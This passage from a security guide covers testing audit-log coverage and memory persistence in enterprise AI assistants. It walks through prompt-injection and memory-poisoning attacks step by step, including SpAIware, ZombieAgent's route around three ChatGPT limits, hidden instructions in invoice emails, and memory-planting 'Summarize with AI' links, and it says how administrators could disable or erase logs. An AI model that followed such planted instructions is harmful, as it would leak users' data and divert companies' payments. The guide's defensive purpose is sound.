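Other vendors have similar exclusions. Microsoft's interaction log leaves out some channels people use to reach Copilot Studio agents, and logging for AI products from other companies costs extra. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*, old meetings that users import into ChatGPT don't appear in its compliance interface for recordings. Reading the documentation is the easiest way to find such gaps, but Datadog's four events were also in Microsoft's documentation.

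### The coverage test

A team can measure audit coverage by causing security-relevant events itself and checking what record each one leaves, much as Datadog did.

1. **List the expected events.** The vendor's documentation gives a starting list, and Microsoft's for Copilot Studio currently has 21 kinds of authoring event. The team adds events from its own connector records and trigger register, because the vendor's list may omit something the company needs.
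2. **Generate each event.** A tester uses a test account and an invented file or supplier, and writes down the time, the account and the exact action. Ordinary questions should vary in wording and come from each application employees use, since Korman's fault depended on how the user asked.
3. **Wait out the log delay.** Datadog found only two related entries after 30 minutes, then waited 24 hours before calling the others missing. Anthropic says new local sessions typically appear within minutes.
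4. **Search.** Someone who didn't generate the events looks for them with an investigator's normal permissions. The search should use the time and the agent's identifier as well as the event's label. Datadog and Microsoft's current documentation give slightly different labels for the change to conversation logging, and a search for the wrong one could look like a missing event.
5. **Score each event.** It passes only if the record has the necessary details, the investigator can retrieve it, and it identifies who or what acted.
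6. **Repeat the test** after product updates, model changes and licence changes, and at regular intervals, because cloud vendors also change their products without notice. A company that tested Copilot Studio only in mid-October 2025 would have passed a log that Datadog found faulty again within a month.

The results for the purchasing assistant might look like this, with invented values:

| Event | Complete | Retrievable | Attributable | Result |
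|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads a contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Same request in different words | No, contract not named | Yes | Yes | Fail |
| Overnight run saves a draft | Yes | Yes | No, lists only the employee | Fail |
| File store refuses a request | Yes | No, only the vendor can search it | Yes | Fail |
| Administrator adds a connector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Administrator turns off conversation logging | No event | No | No | Fail |

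Coverage here is two out of six, or 33%. The percentage is useful for comparing one test with the next, but it gives every event equal weight. Microsoft's list includes changes to an agent's icon, and a log that captured those but missed changes to authentication could still score well. The team should name the few events that every investigation would need and separately report any the log misses.

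### How many repeats are enough

A single successful test says little about an event that appears only some of the time. After n clean repeats, the 3/n rule gives the approximate upper limit on the miss rate p at 95% confidence. The exact limit is the value of p that makes the chance of no misses in n independent repeats, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 60 repeats produce no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate, p, is 4.9%, so the log could still be losing about one event in 20. A single miss in 60 raises that limit to about 7.7% and proves that the fault exists.

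Large faults take far fewer repeats to find. If the log misses an event half the time, five repeats have about a 97% chance of revealing the fault. A reasonable plan is to repeat every event five times after each update, and to automate 60 or more repeats for the few events that matter most. Repeating all 21 Copilot Studio events 60 times would take 1,260 actions, which is too many to do by hand.

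The formula assumes that one repeat doesn't predict the next. If a tester runs the same script 60 times in ten minutes from one account, every repeat shares the same licence, server and wording, so a fault that depends on any of these will appear nearly every time or not at all. The team should spread the repeats over several days, accounts and applications.

Even a good estimate of the miss rate describes only ordinary use. It doesn't apply to someone who knows how to produce a gap. Korman could make Copilot omit the file from the audit record whenever he chose. To cover deliberate insiders, the company needs a second record from a different system. For example, if the purchasing assistant fetches contracts through a connector, the file store can log each request itself, so the company doesn't depend on the assistant's own list.

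### Retention

The records also have to outlast the delay before anyone asks for them. Default periods vary widely, even within one vendor.

| Record | Default period |
|---|---|
| Microsoft audit records for Entra ID, Exchange, OneDrive and SharePoint, with a premium licence | One year |
| Other Microsoft audit records | 180 days |
| GitHub audit log | 180 days |
| Anthropic audit log download | Previous 180 days |
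| Anthropic activity feed | Six years |
| Anthropic transcripts of sessions on users' computers | Six years, or 30 days in organisations set up for US health data |
| Anthropic transcripts of cloud sessions | No fixed period |

Copilot has its own category in Microsoft's log, so its records presumably fall under the 180-day default. In the purchasing case, a record from 10 November would expire around 9 May, a month before the suspicious offer arrived. Customers can extend the period to as long as ten years with an additional licence. According to Microsoft's training material, the longer periods depend on the licence of the user whose action created the record. A company should check which period applies to an assistant's service identity, since an account that doesn't belong to a person may lack the required licence.

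After an incident, the company can't recover expired records by extending retention, or capture earlier activity by turning on a log. Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, the Chinese edition of its FAQ, states that the activity feed starts when the organisation first enables the Compliance API. The company should therefore enable it before the pilot, even though there may be little to record then.

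A company that keeps its own copy of the records doesn't depend on the vendor's retention periods, but the export can lose records too. Anthropic warns that if each export of local sessions starts exactly where the last one ended, it can permanently skip a session whose final call was still being indexed. The time ranges of consecutive exports need to overlap by a few minutes, and the company then removes the duplicates.

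### Tampering and the off switch

An intruder with administrative rights may try to switch off a log or delete its contents. For each log, the team should write down who can do either, and whether doing so creates an event somewhere that person can't reach.

Customers can't stop Microsoft from collecting administrative activity in Copilot Studio, but an administrator with the right privileges can disable audit logging in Purview, where customers search that activity. An administrator can also set the retention of Copilot conversations to zero days, which removes the text while the activity log still looks normal.

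Only the Primary Owner, the highest role in a customer's organisation, can turn Anthropic's Compliance API on or off. This prevents ordinary administrators from stopping the record, but someone who compromised the Primary Owner's account still could. According to its training course, Anthropic doesn't capture activity events or transcripts of sessions on employees' computers while the API is off.

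More people can often delete records. Anthropic no longer returns a cloud session once someone has deleted it. Transcripts from Claude Tag disappear when someone removes or deletes the Slack channel. An older version of Microsoft's privacy documentation says users can delete their own Copilot history. A company that needs such records should test what an investigator can still retrieve after a deletion.

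In local sessions, the program on the employee's computer also sends the earlier conversation back to Anthropic with each request, so someone who controls that program could insert an answer that Claude never gave. Anthropic marks any answer in that conversation that it can't match to one it captured, and an investigator should treat marked answers as unverified.

The main protection is a separate copy that the assistant's administrators can't edit or delete. The export should run under its own read-only account, because a Compliance API key can also carry permission to delete chats and files. The assistant's own identities should have no access to the copy. An alert for changes to logging settings is useful, but the Datadog case shows that the event that should trigger it may be missing. The team therefore needs to send the regular test event described earlier for live telemetry and check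 that it reaches the archive.

### Whether to keep the text of prompts

Investigators have good reason to want the full text, because metadata only identifies the email or file the assistant opened. By the time they look, an attacker may have deleted the email, or someone may have edited the file. A transcript preserves the words the model received, which are the best evidence of what influenced it.

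The same transcript may contain an employee's question about an illness, a complaint about a manager, or personal details from a supplier's email. It can also contain passwords. Anthropic warns that it doesn't mask credentials, web addresses or personal data in transcripts. Storing transcripts together creates a valuable target for attackers, so keeping them to help with one breach could make another much worse.

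Leaving the text out of the event stream reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Anthropic notes that an error message can repeat part of a request even when an administrator has turned content capture off. Cowork's stream also always includes users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders.

Detailed records can also create legal risks. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a concern from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows Copilot consulted certain files, an opponent in a lawsuit may demand those files as potentially relevant. Copilot may have opened some of them only briefly while searching. This is a reason to choose a retention period deliberately, taking account of legal advice and any legal duty to keep logs. It isn't a good reason to leave gaps in the logs, because the company would lose its own evidence too.

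Microsoft's separation of metadata from text is sensible because the security team can search the activity log every day and open the text only for a particular case. Soto's article shows how easily a company can undo this. He explains why Microsoft keeps prompts out of the audit log, then exports them from eDiscovery into Splunk, a widely used SIEM made by his employer, so that analysts can search for attacks. The searches may well find some, but everyone with access to the Splunk index can now read what employees asked.

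A company that keeps the text can limit the harm by storing it apart from the SIEM, requiring two people from different departments to approve access for a named case, and recording every reading. It can also replace recognised passwords with keyed fingerprints, which let an investigator check whether a known password appeared without displaying it. Employees should know what the company keeps and who may read it. If they expect a manager to browse their prompts, some will probably move to personal accounts, where the company has no record.

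The company can justify different retention periods for the two copies of the purchasing assistant. The overnight copy runs without an employee, so its transcripts contain no private questions, and nobody can later recall what happened. The company should keep those transcripts in full, under the same access rules, for at least as long as a leaked price could be useful to a competitor. For the daytime copy, it can keep the metadata just as long and the text for a shorter period, perhaps 90 days. An investigation that begins after the text is deleted would not have the employee's exact words.

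## Persistence: what remains after the session or the permission ends

Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete what the assistant kept from it. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that a memory saved from a chat can remain after they delete the chat. Microsoft likewise says that a policy that deletes Microsoft 365 Copilot chats after three months leaves users' memories in place. The purchasing company could therefore delete the daytime copy's text after 90 days, and its assistant could still act on a sentence from one of the deleted conversations.

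Access can also continue after the reason for it has ended. For example, an employee may authorise the mail connector in March and leave in June, while a nightly task created under their account keeps running.

### Building the persistence register

A persistence register lists every place where something from one session can affect a later one. The team starts from the data-flow diagram and marks each store that the assistant can write to, along with each store that feeds text into its context. For the purchasing assistant, the first half of the register might look like this:

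| Store | Who can write to it | Who is affected | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | The user, or the assistant acting on text it has read | That user | Until someone deletes it |
| Custom instructions (standing preferences) | The user; an administrator, for company-wide text | That user, or everyone | Until someone changes them |
| Project rules and skills (saved instructions for a kind of job) | Anyone with editing rights | Everyone working in the project | Until someone edits the file |
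| Search index | Anyone who can send an email or edit a file it covers | Everyone whose searches return the item | Until the source is gone and the index refreshes |
| Scheduled tasks | The user; the assistant, if it has a scheduling tool | Whoever relies on the results | Until the end date, if there is one |
| Access tokens (credentials that let a connector return without a new sign-in) | The connected system, when a user authorises the connector | The account's owner | Until they expire or someone revokes them |
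| Agents and shared workspaces the assistant created | The assistant, then every member with editing rights | Every member | Until an owner deletes them |

The second half covers inspection and removal. Its last column varies most between products, so the team should confirm each entry by testing.

| Store | How to inspect it | How to delete it | After the user or connector goes |
|---|---|---|---|
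| Saved memory | Settings page, then questions in a new session | Delete the memory and every source that repeats it | Survives the connector; may end with the account |
| Custom instructions | Settings page | Clear the text | Survive the connector; company-wide text survives the user |
| Project rules and skills | The files and their version history | Restore an earlier version, then look for copies | Survive both |
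| Search index | Search for a phrase from the item | Delete the source and refresh the index | A shared index survives the user |
| Scheduled tasks | Each user's task list | Delete the task and stop any current run | May keep running, or fail without notice |
| Access tokens | The connected system's list of authorised applications | Revoke the authorisation there | May work after the assistant stops listing the connector |
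| Created agents and workspaces | Lists of agents, owners and members | Delete the agent and its own tokens | May survive both and have no owner |

OpenAI deletes members' saved memories when the owner of a ChatGPT Business workspace turns memory off, but it keeps an individual user's existing memories when that user turns saved memory off. Copilot stores memories in a hidden folder of the user's Exchange mailbox, according to a Microsoft (2026) roadmap entry, so a company that preserves a former employee's mailbox probably preserves the memories too.

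Teams often leave out stores that don't look like memory. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) points to database rows, files in shared storage, scheduler queues and settings that another agent reads later. These often have no record of the prompt that produced them. The purchasing assistant's drafts folder is one such store. The assistant can save a draft containing a false payment term, find it in a mailbox search a month later, and treat it as something the employee wrote. The register therefore needs a row for the assistant's own output.

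### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for places to stop it. Brodt and colleagues apply the idea to what they call promptware, meaning text, images or audio that cause a language model to carry out malicious activity through the application around it. Their chain has seven stages:

1. **Initial access:** the attacker's instructions enter the model's context through prompt injection.
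2. **Privilege escalation:** the instructions get the model to do something its training or its developer's rules would make it refuse (jailbreaking).
3. **Reconnaissance:** the model reports which data, tools and other agents are within reach.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions remain available to later sessions.
5. **Command and control:** the attacker sends new instructions to the compromised assistant.
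6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. **Actions on objective:** the attacker steals data, moves money or causes some other harm.

An attack can skip stages, and most stages don't depend on persistence. A thief who needs only one document can take it in a single session. Remote control depends on persistence because the attacker would otherwise have to inject the instructions again in every conversation. It also requires the assistant to fetch text from the internet. In ZombAI, an October 2024 demonstration, a planted memory made ChatGPT repeatedly check a GitHub page for new commands. The researcher could change what the assistant did by editing the page. A defender could have stopped this by blocking either the planted memory or the requests to GitHub.

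Persistence takes two main forms. In the retrieval-dependent form, the instructions stay in an email, document or calendar invitation and return whenever a search finds that item. In the retrieval-independent form, the application automatically loads them from a store such as saved memory. Automatic loading guarantees that the instructions enter the context, but the model may still not follow them, so Brodt and colleagues' claim that the second form guarantees reactivation is, strictly, too strong.

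The paper reviews 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The number of attacks with four or more stages is at least 21 in the abstract but at least fifteen in the introduction. In the analysis, fifteen of these attacks date from 2025 and January 2026 and seven from 2024, for a total of 22, which largely explains the difference. None of the three cases from 2023 had more than three stages, and no attack in the review had more than five.

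The case list marks 17 of the 36 cases as persistent. Nine rely on retrieval, six on stores that load automatically, and one on a code repository. The other, Reprompt, lasts only for the session and is one of two cases in which the attacker kept control through prompts alone. The paper defines persistence as instructions surviving across sessions, so counting Reprompt as persistent stretches that definition.

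The increase in stages shows that longer attacks are possible against real products. It is weaker evidence of what criminals do, because most of the cases are researchers' demonstrations and the review selected prominent ones. Products also gained memory and connectors over the same period, so researchers had more stages to demonstrate.

### From SpAIware to ZombieAgent

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an early attack of this kind, from 2024. A user asked ChatGPT's macOS app to analyse an untrusted web page or document, and instructions in it made ChatGPT save a new memory. From then on, ChatGPT sent the attacker every message and reply, including those in new chats, by putting the text in the address of an invisible image.

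OpenAI's web version already checked for such images, but each client program had to apply the check, and the new macOS app didn't. The researcher had reported in May 2024 that a web page could plant memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security one. He followed up with a full demonstration in June. OpenAI's September fix blocked the images, but Embrace The Red notes that a web page could still write to memory.

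By late 2025, OpenAI had added limits on how ChatGPT could combine memory, connectors and web addresses. Radware found a way past them, which it published in January 2026 as ZombieAgent. The persistent version works as follows:

1. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions, and also gets a file to the user.
2. The user shares the file with ChatGPT. Text in the file saves two rules to memory. One tells ChatGPT to find the attacker's email by its subject line before every answer and follow it. The other tells it to save any sensitive information the user mentions.
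3. The user later opens a new chat and asks about something else. ChatGPT loads its memory and opens the email through the Gmail connector.
4. ChatGPT follows the email's instructions, sends data to the attacker from OpenAI's servers, and then answers the question.

The first of OpenAI's limits prevented ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had already used a connector, but it could still use memory first and a connector afterward. A second limit stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses stored in memory, but here the memory only pointed to an email that contained the addresses. A third limit allowed ChatGPT to open an address only exactly as given, so it couldn't add stolen data to one. The researchers therefore supplied a fixed address for each letter and digit, and the sequence of requests spelled out the data.

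All three limits applied to individual steps, and the attack reached the same result through other steps. A security team reviewing such a product should therefore ask the vendor about whole sequences of steps, such as whether text from an outside file can ever determine which email the assistant reads a week later.

Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December, 81 days later. Radware doesn't describe what OpenAI changed, so customers can't tell from its account whether a file can still write to memory or whether the fix removed any rules planted earlier. They therefore need to inspect existing memories themselves.

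OECD's incident database entry *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* states that thefts had already occurred. That statement comes from an AI-generated summary, and Radware's post describes only demonstrations.

Radware also showed that persistence can cause harm without any theft. Its researchers altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice. In another demonstration, ChatGPT sent email addresses from the user's inbox to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same instructions to each address.

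Because the planted rule refers to an email, an attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending another email with the same subject. Radware doesn't describe testing this, and Brodt and colleagues don't list ZombieAgent as a case of remote control. But if the company deletes the email and leaves the rule in the assistant's memory, the next email with that subject could restart the attack.

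### Recommendations planted by ordinary companies

Some legitimate businesses have tried to write to assistants' memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that attempted this. They came from 31 companies, including one security vendor, in fields such as finance, health and legal services.

A typical link is behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". The link pre-fills a prompt for the assistant to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also include passages of marketing copy. Free software can generate these buttons, and its promoters describe it as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

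The 50 prompts are good evidence that companies are attempting this, but not of how often it works. Microsoft doesn't report how many users clicked or how many memories were saved. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

A successful attempt on the purchasing assistant would be hard to notice. An employee clicks the button on a supplier's blog, and weeks later the assistant favours that supplier in a comparison. No data leaves the company and no forbidden tool runs, so the alerts for the overnight copy wouldn't help. The best evidence is a memory-list entry that the employee doesn't recognise.

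Microsoft advises security teams to search email, Teams messages and click records for links that open an assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember", "trusted source" or "in future conversations". A match in the email log shows only that a link arrived. The team then has to find out who clicked and inspect what the assistant has stored in memory for those users. The search would miss a prompt that avoids the listed words.

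### Attacks spread over several sessions

An attacker can also split a task across sessions so that no single one looks harmful. In one of Azarafrooz's examples, a secret from a configuration file reappears in a "weekly digest" and is later sent outside the company, attached to a status update. By then, nothing marks the text as coming from a protected file.

Azarafrooz built a benchmark to test whether a language model can detect such attacks. It has 26 attack scenarios and 28 harmless ones, half of which are designed to look suspicious. In the first version, ordinary work surrounds the attack. In the second, another model rewrites the sessions so that each looks authorised, but keeps the attack's technical details. The same model family, Claude, judged the scenarios from three kinds of input.

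| What the judge read | Attacks found, first version | Attacks found, rewritten version | False alarms in 14 suspicious-looking harmless scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 |
| The full log at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| Up to 50 selected fragments from all sessions | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

The full logs took up only about 5% of the model's context on average, so the model missed attacks even though it had all the text. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution by harmless material. Selecting the most unusual fragments first seems to help, but the study is small, its scenarios are synthetic, and Azarafrooz warns that most of the differences are within the margin of error. The rewriting also targeted the judge that reads sessions separately, so that judge's fall to 14 is partly due to the study's design.

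The three judges combined still missed five of the rewritten attacks, so a company shouldn't rely on this kind of detection to make up for unlabelled stores. The purchasing assistant's controller could instead attach the session identifier and the source email to every draft and saved note. An investigator could then trace a strange payment term back to the supplier who introduced it.

### What users can see and delete

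Most advice on memory poisoning starts with reading the assistant's list of memories. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how complete such lists were in five commercial assistants during June and July 2026. They invented two people, each with 83 personal details whose values were unlikely to occur elsewhere, and revealed these details to the assistants in ordinary conversations. They then deleted the chats, kept the saved memory, and compared the visible list with what the assistants could still recall. In another test, they deleted both the chats and the memory and waited 48 hours before asking again.

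The table leaves out the fifth assistant, the companion app Replika. The last column averages all the deletion tests, including some in which the original text contained the word "remember".

| Assistant | Details stored | Details in the visible list | Answers revealing a detail after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 17.8% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 3.7% |
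| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 2.1% |

The deletion figures don't give a reliable ranking. In one set-up, deleting Copilot's memory reduced the share of direct questions that revealed a detail only from 24.8% to 23.8%. In another, the share fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. The results may differ because some deletions hadn't taken effect. The researchers also used free consumer accounts, and a company's version may store and delete memories differently. The study does show that an empty memory list doesn't prove the stored details are gone.

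Assistants can also store more details in memory without an attacker's involvement. In some tests, the invented user pasted in a document or email that happened to contain words like "remember", then asked for help with it. The share of details Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude's from 31.3% to 47.0%. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its enterprise product, saves information only when there is a clear intent to remember. A supplier's email that says "please remember our new bank details" would be a good test of whether the product acts on the sender's intent or only the user's.

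An assistant can also disclose stored details during ordinary work. When Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails, 71% of the stored details reached an outside recipient at least once, although none had appeared in the current conversation. An assistant that remembers one supplier's terms could reveal them to another supplier in the same way.

### The removal test

A team can test removal by planting harmless markers in each store and then trying to get rid of them. Each marker should be an invented fact that nobody could guess, such as a 43-day payment term for a supplier that doesn't exist. Using a different supplier for each store shows which store a surviving marker came from.

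1. **Plant the markers.** Using a test account, the tester puts one in each store by the normal route: a saved memory, a project rule, an indexed file, a scheduled task and so on. Another arrives in an email from outside that contains the word "remember".
2. **Confirm that they work.** In a new session, the assistant should produce each marker. If it never does, its absence later proves nothing. A second account that never received the markers serves as a control.
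3. **Revoke access without deleting anything.** The tester removes the connector and records which markers still appear, whether the scheduled task runs, and whether the connected system logs any further requests. On a second pass, the tester removes the user and checks the shared stores from a colleague's account. These results fill in the register's last column.
4. **Delete.** The tester follows the vendor's instructions for each store and notes the time. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's list of sources includes saved memories, the memory summary, regular and archived chats, library files and connected apps.
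5. **Wait.** OpenAI says deletions can take time to spread through its systems. The 48 hours in Jarin and colleagues' study are a reasonable minimum.
6. **Check every store directly,** including the drafts folder and any agents or workspaces the assistant created.
7. **Ask in a fresh session.** The tester restores the account and the connector if necessary, then asks an open question, a specific question, and for a piece of work that would need the marker.

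The last step needs several kinds of question because an assistant may omit a detail from one answer and include it in another. In Jarin and colleagues' study, when asked directly, Copilot denied having stored a birth date, but it disclosed the date in response to a different prompt.

The questions must never include the marker's value. If the tester asks whether the assistant remembers the 43-day term, the assistant may save the term again from the question. The fresh session should be an ordinary chat, because a temporary chat doesn't use memory, so the test would pass even if the deletion had failed.

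A single clean answer is weak evidence, so the tester should repeat the questions and apply the 3/n rule to the results. The test also can't detect copies the vendor keeps internally. OpenAI, for example, may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Such copies matter for confidentiality, but their existence doesn't mean the assistant can still use them.

### What an incident team clears, and in what order

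If the team deletes a planted memory while its source is still in the mailbox, the assistant may read the source and save the memory again. The order of the work therefore matters. After an attack like ZombieAgent, a team could proceed as follows:

1. **Stop the assistant.** The team disables its connectors, pauses scheduled tasks and suspends any agents it created, so that nothing can rewrite a store during the clean-up.
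2. **Revoke its tokens.** Pausing the assistant doesn't stop an attacker who has copied a token. The team saves the list of authorisations, revokes them in each connected system, and replaces any passwords or keys the assistant could have read.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** The team copies memories, instructions, project rules, task definitions and the relevant transcripts. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, administrators can search and export memories through eDiscovery. In ChatGPT Business, the team should do this before turning memory off for the workspace, because that deletes the saved memories.
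4. **Remove the source.** The team deletes the attacker's email or file from every mailbox and shared folder, then refreshes the search index.
5. **Clear the stores that load automatically.** These are saved memory, custom instructions, project rules and skills. Restoring a version from before the attack is safer than editing out a suspicious sentence, because the attacker may have added others.
6. **Delete tasks and agents** that the assistant created after the attack began, along with their tokens.
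7. **Look for copies.** The team searches drafts, sent messages, tickets and other users' memories. Brodt and colleagues describe a worm, Morris II, that had email assistants copy its instructions into outgoing messages.
8. **Test, then reconnect.** The team asks questions in a fresh session with the connectors off. It then restores the connectors one at a time with new tokens, and watches the first runs.

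If the assistant ran an attacker's code on a computer, these steps aren't enough, and the team has to treat that computer as compromised even if the assistant's memories are all clean. In several of the cases Brodt and colleagues reviewed, the attacker used the assistant only to install conventional malware, which then provided persistence and remote control.

### Disabling memory or limiting it

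Turning memory off is the simplest protection, and administrators can often do it centrally. Microsoft 365 Copilot has memory on by default. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, turning off the Enhanced Personalization setting disables all of Copilot's memory features, and administrators can do this for selected groups.

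Disabling the assistant's memory gives only partial protection. Nine of the 17 persistent attacks in Brodt and colleagues' list relied on emails, documents or similar content that the assistant retrieved, and an assistant without memory would still retrieve it. Employees would also have to repeat their preferences, and some might paste the same long instructions into every chat, so an old mistake in those instructions could still persist.

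Limiting memory preserves more of its usefulness than switching it off, but current controls make this difficult. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can switch memory off, delete single items after discovering them, or choose a temporary chat before they start. None of these helps a user who realises halfway through a conversation that the assistant shouldn't remember it.

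Xu and colleagues collected 179 examples from 146 people of things they had told an assistant and later wanted it to forget. They sorted these into 15 categories, then built a filter called FENCE that keeps any conversation in a user's chosen categories out of memory. The 15 people who tried it found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. The study didn't test whether the filter resists attackers. It would probably let through an attacker's planted preference for one supplier, because that isn't sensitive personal information.

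A company could reverse this type of rule and list the few things the assistant may remember, such as the employee's language and preferred format. The assistant would not remember anything about suppliers, prices, payments or which sources to trust. The rule should also depend on where the text came from, because a preference the employee typed deserves more trust than the same sentence in a supplier's file.

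Brodt and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm each write to long-term memory. This would help most if the confirmation showed the exact text and its source. But people approve many requests they should refuse, and a short sentence about a trusted supplier looks harmless.

Expiry limits the damage from a planted memory that nobody has noticed, but it may not be available. According to Microsoft's Copilot documentation, administrators have no control that enforces retention rules specifically for memory. The feature in Microsoft's August 2026 roadmap entry would preserve earlier versions of memory items for investigators. This would help them establish when a planted memory appeared, but it wouldn't make active memories expire.

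The overnight copy of the purchasing assistant should have no memory. No user's preferences matter during its run, and shared memory would undo the separation between suppliers' sessions.

The daytime copy could keep a short list of formatting preferences that expire after 90 days if the product passes the removal test and can exclude text the assistant has retrieved. Otherwise, the company should turn memory off there too. Employees can put their preferences in custom instructions, as long as the assistant has no permission to edit them.

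## A worked threat model from access review to decision

The purchasing assistant serves one department with a limited set of suppliers. An assistant that handles everybody's mail reads text from many more strangers, enough that a security team can estimate how often an attack will succeed.

This example uses an invented engineering firm of 2,000 people that wants an assistant to sort every inbox at 6 a.m. on working days. Nobody watches while the assistant reads the new mail, searches for related files, moves messages into folders and writes a summary, which the employee reads at 9. The firm's figures are all assumptions, including its costs and test results.

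### The completed access review

| Connector | Identity | Allowed | Withheld | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Each employee's, delegated | Search, read, move between folders | Send, delete, change forwarding rules | Approve |
| File store | Each employee's, delegated | Search, read | Edit, share, delete | Approve |
| Summary page | Assistant's own service account | Write one summary per employee | Write to any other page | Approve |

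The reviewer has good reason to approve all three rows. The assistant needs this access to do its job, and it can't send, delete or share anything. An egress allowlist limits its own connections to the mail server, the file store, the summary page and the model provider.

The table has no row for the assistant's memory, because memory came switched on with the product and isn't a connector. The table also doesn't show that the deployment has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. The assistant reads outsiders' text, opens private data and changes state when it moves a message, so under that rule it shouldn't run unsupervised.

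### The four answers

| Question | Answer for this deployment |
|---|---|
| Triggers | A timetable starts each run, and anyone who can email an employee can put text into it. No person is present. |
| Behavioural visibility | The employee sees a summary three hours later. Security operations receives tool events but has no alert for unusual filing. |
| Audit coverage | In the coverage test, 14 of 18 events left a usable record (assumed). Saving a memory left none. |
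| Persistence | The assistant saves sorting preferences to memory. An administrator reviews them every 90 days (assumed). |

The last three answers affect one another. The product doesn't produce an event when it saves a new memory, so the team would have to base an alert on the effects of a planted memory, such as a sudden change in where messages go.

### Two attack paths and an accident

Microsoft advises threat modellers to start with assets, not attacks. To build an attack path, the team chooses something the firm needs to protect and names a harm to it. It then works backwards through the access record to a row in the trigger register. The team notes what could stop each step, and whether that safeguard is ordinary code, the model's behaviour or a person. The path belongs in the threat model if an outsider could complete it using only permissions the reviewer approved.

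The first path starts from the firm's money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes research that the security company Barracuda published in October 2026. One of Barracuda's real-world examples was an invoice email with a hidden block of text. The text told the AI that summarised the inbox to add a false priority action changing a supplier's payment details. At the invented firm, the attack would work like this:

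1. An attacker emails an invoice with hidden text to someone in accounts. Software that removes invisible text could stop the attack here.
2. The 6 a.m. run reads the email, and the model follows the hidden text. Only the model's resistance could stop this step.
3. The summary lists an urgent change to a supplier's bank details. Code could require every item to show the address of the original sender.
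4. The employee makes the change, and the firm pays the attacker. A rule that accounts staff must phone the supplier on a number already on file could stop this step.

The phone call is the most dependable of these controls because it works whether or not the model followed the text. Barracuda likewise recommends human approval for payments and supplier changes. Its report shows that people are attempting such attacks, but Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. The sample email it analysed had the same mailbox in its "From" and "To" fields and looked like internal correspondence, so a control that trusts internal mail has to verify where a message came from.

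In the second path, the asset is the confidential content of an employee's mail:

1. An attacker's email reaches any employee, and the morning run reads it.
2. The model saves a sorting preference that the attacker wrote. Switching memory off would prevent this.
3. On later mornings, the stored preference leads the assistant to add a link to the summary. The link's address contains text from that day's mail. Code could remove every link except those to messages in the employee's own mailbox.
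4. The employee clicks the link, and the browser sends the text to the attacker's server.

The reviewer recorded that the assistant can't send mail, and the egress allowlist works as designed. Neither prevents the leak, because the request comes from the employee's browser. Deleting the attacker's email wouldn't end the leak either, since the preference is now in memory.

The accident involves no attacker. In March, an engineer asks the assistant to keep a talkative subcontractor's messages out of the inbox, and the assistant saves the preference. In June, the subcontractor sends formal notice of a claim that the firm must answer within 14 days. The assistant files the notice in a folder that nobody opens, as instructed, and the firm misses the deadline. The 90-day memory review doesn't help, because the preference is genuine and the engineer remembers setting it.

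An engineer who sees an empty-looking inbox has no reason to suspect an error. The firm could keep a list of senders and phrases, such as "notice of claim", and have code always leave matching messages in the inbox.

### Expected compromises and exposed user-days

The estimate uses these inputs:

| Input | Assumed value | How the firm could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees using the assistant | 2,000 | Licence records |
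| External emails per person per working day | 30 | Mail server log |
| Working days a year | 250 | Calendar |
| Share of those emails carrying an injection | 1 in 100,000 | Partly, from quarantined mail |
| Share of injections the model follows | 1% | The developer's tests and its own |
| Share of messages that users would ask about | One fifth | A pilot |
| Interval between memory reviews | 90 days | The firm sets it |
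| Longest time for an alert to end a compromise | 2 days | A timed drill |

The assistant would read 2,000 × 30 × 250 = 15 million external emails a year. At one attempt per 100,000 emails, that is 150 attempts a year, and a 1% success rate gives 1.5 expected compromises. By the repeated-attempt formula, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%.

How long each compromise lasts also matters. An exposed user-day is one day on which one user's assistant follows an attacker's instructions. The expected number of exposed user-days per year is the expected number of compromises per year multiplied by their average length in days. These are calendar days because memories last through weekends.

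| Design (all figures assumed) | Attempts | Compromises | Days each | Exposed user-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts all mail, nothing persists | 150 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sorts all mail, memory reviewed every 90 days | 150 | 1.5 | 45 | 67.5 |
| Same, with an alert that ends each compromise within 2 days | 150 | 1.5 | 2 at most | 3 at most |
| Reads only messages a user asks about, nothing persists | 30 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

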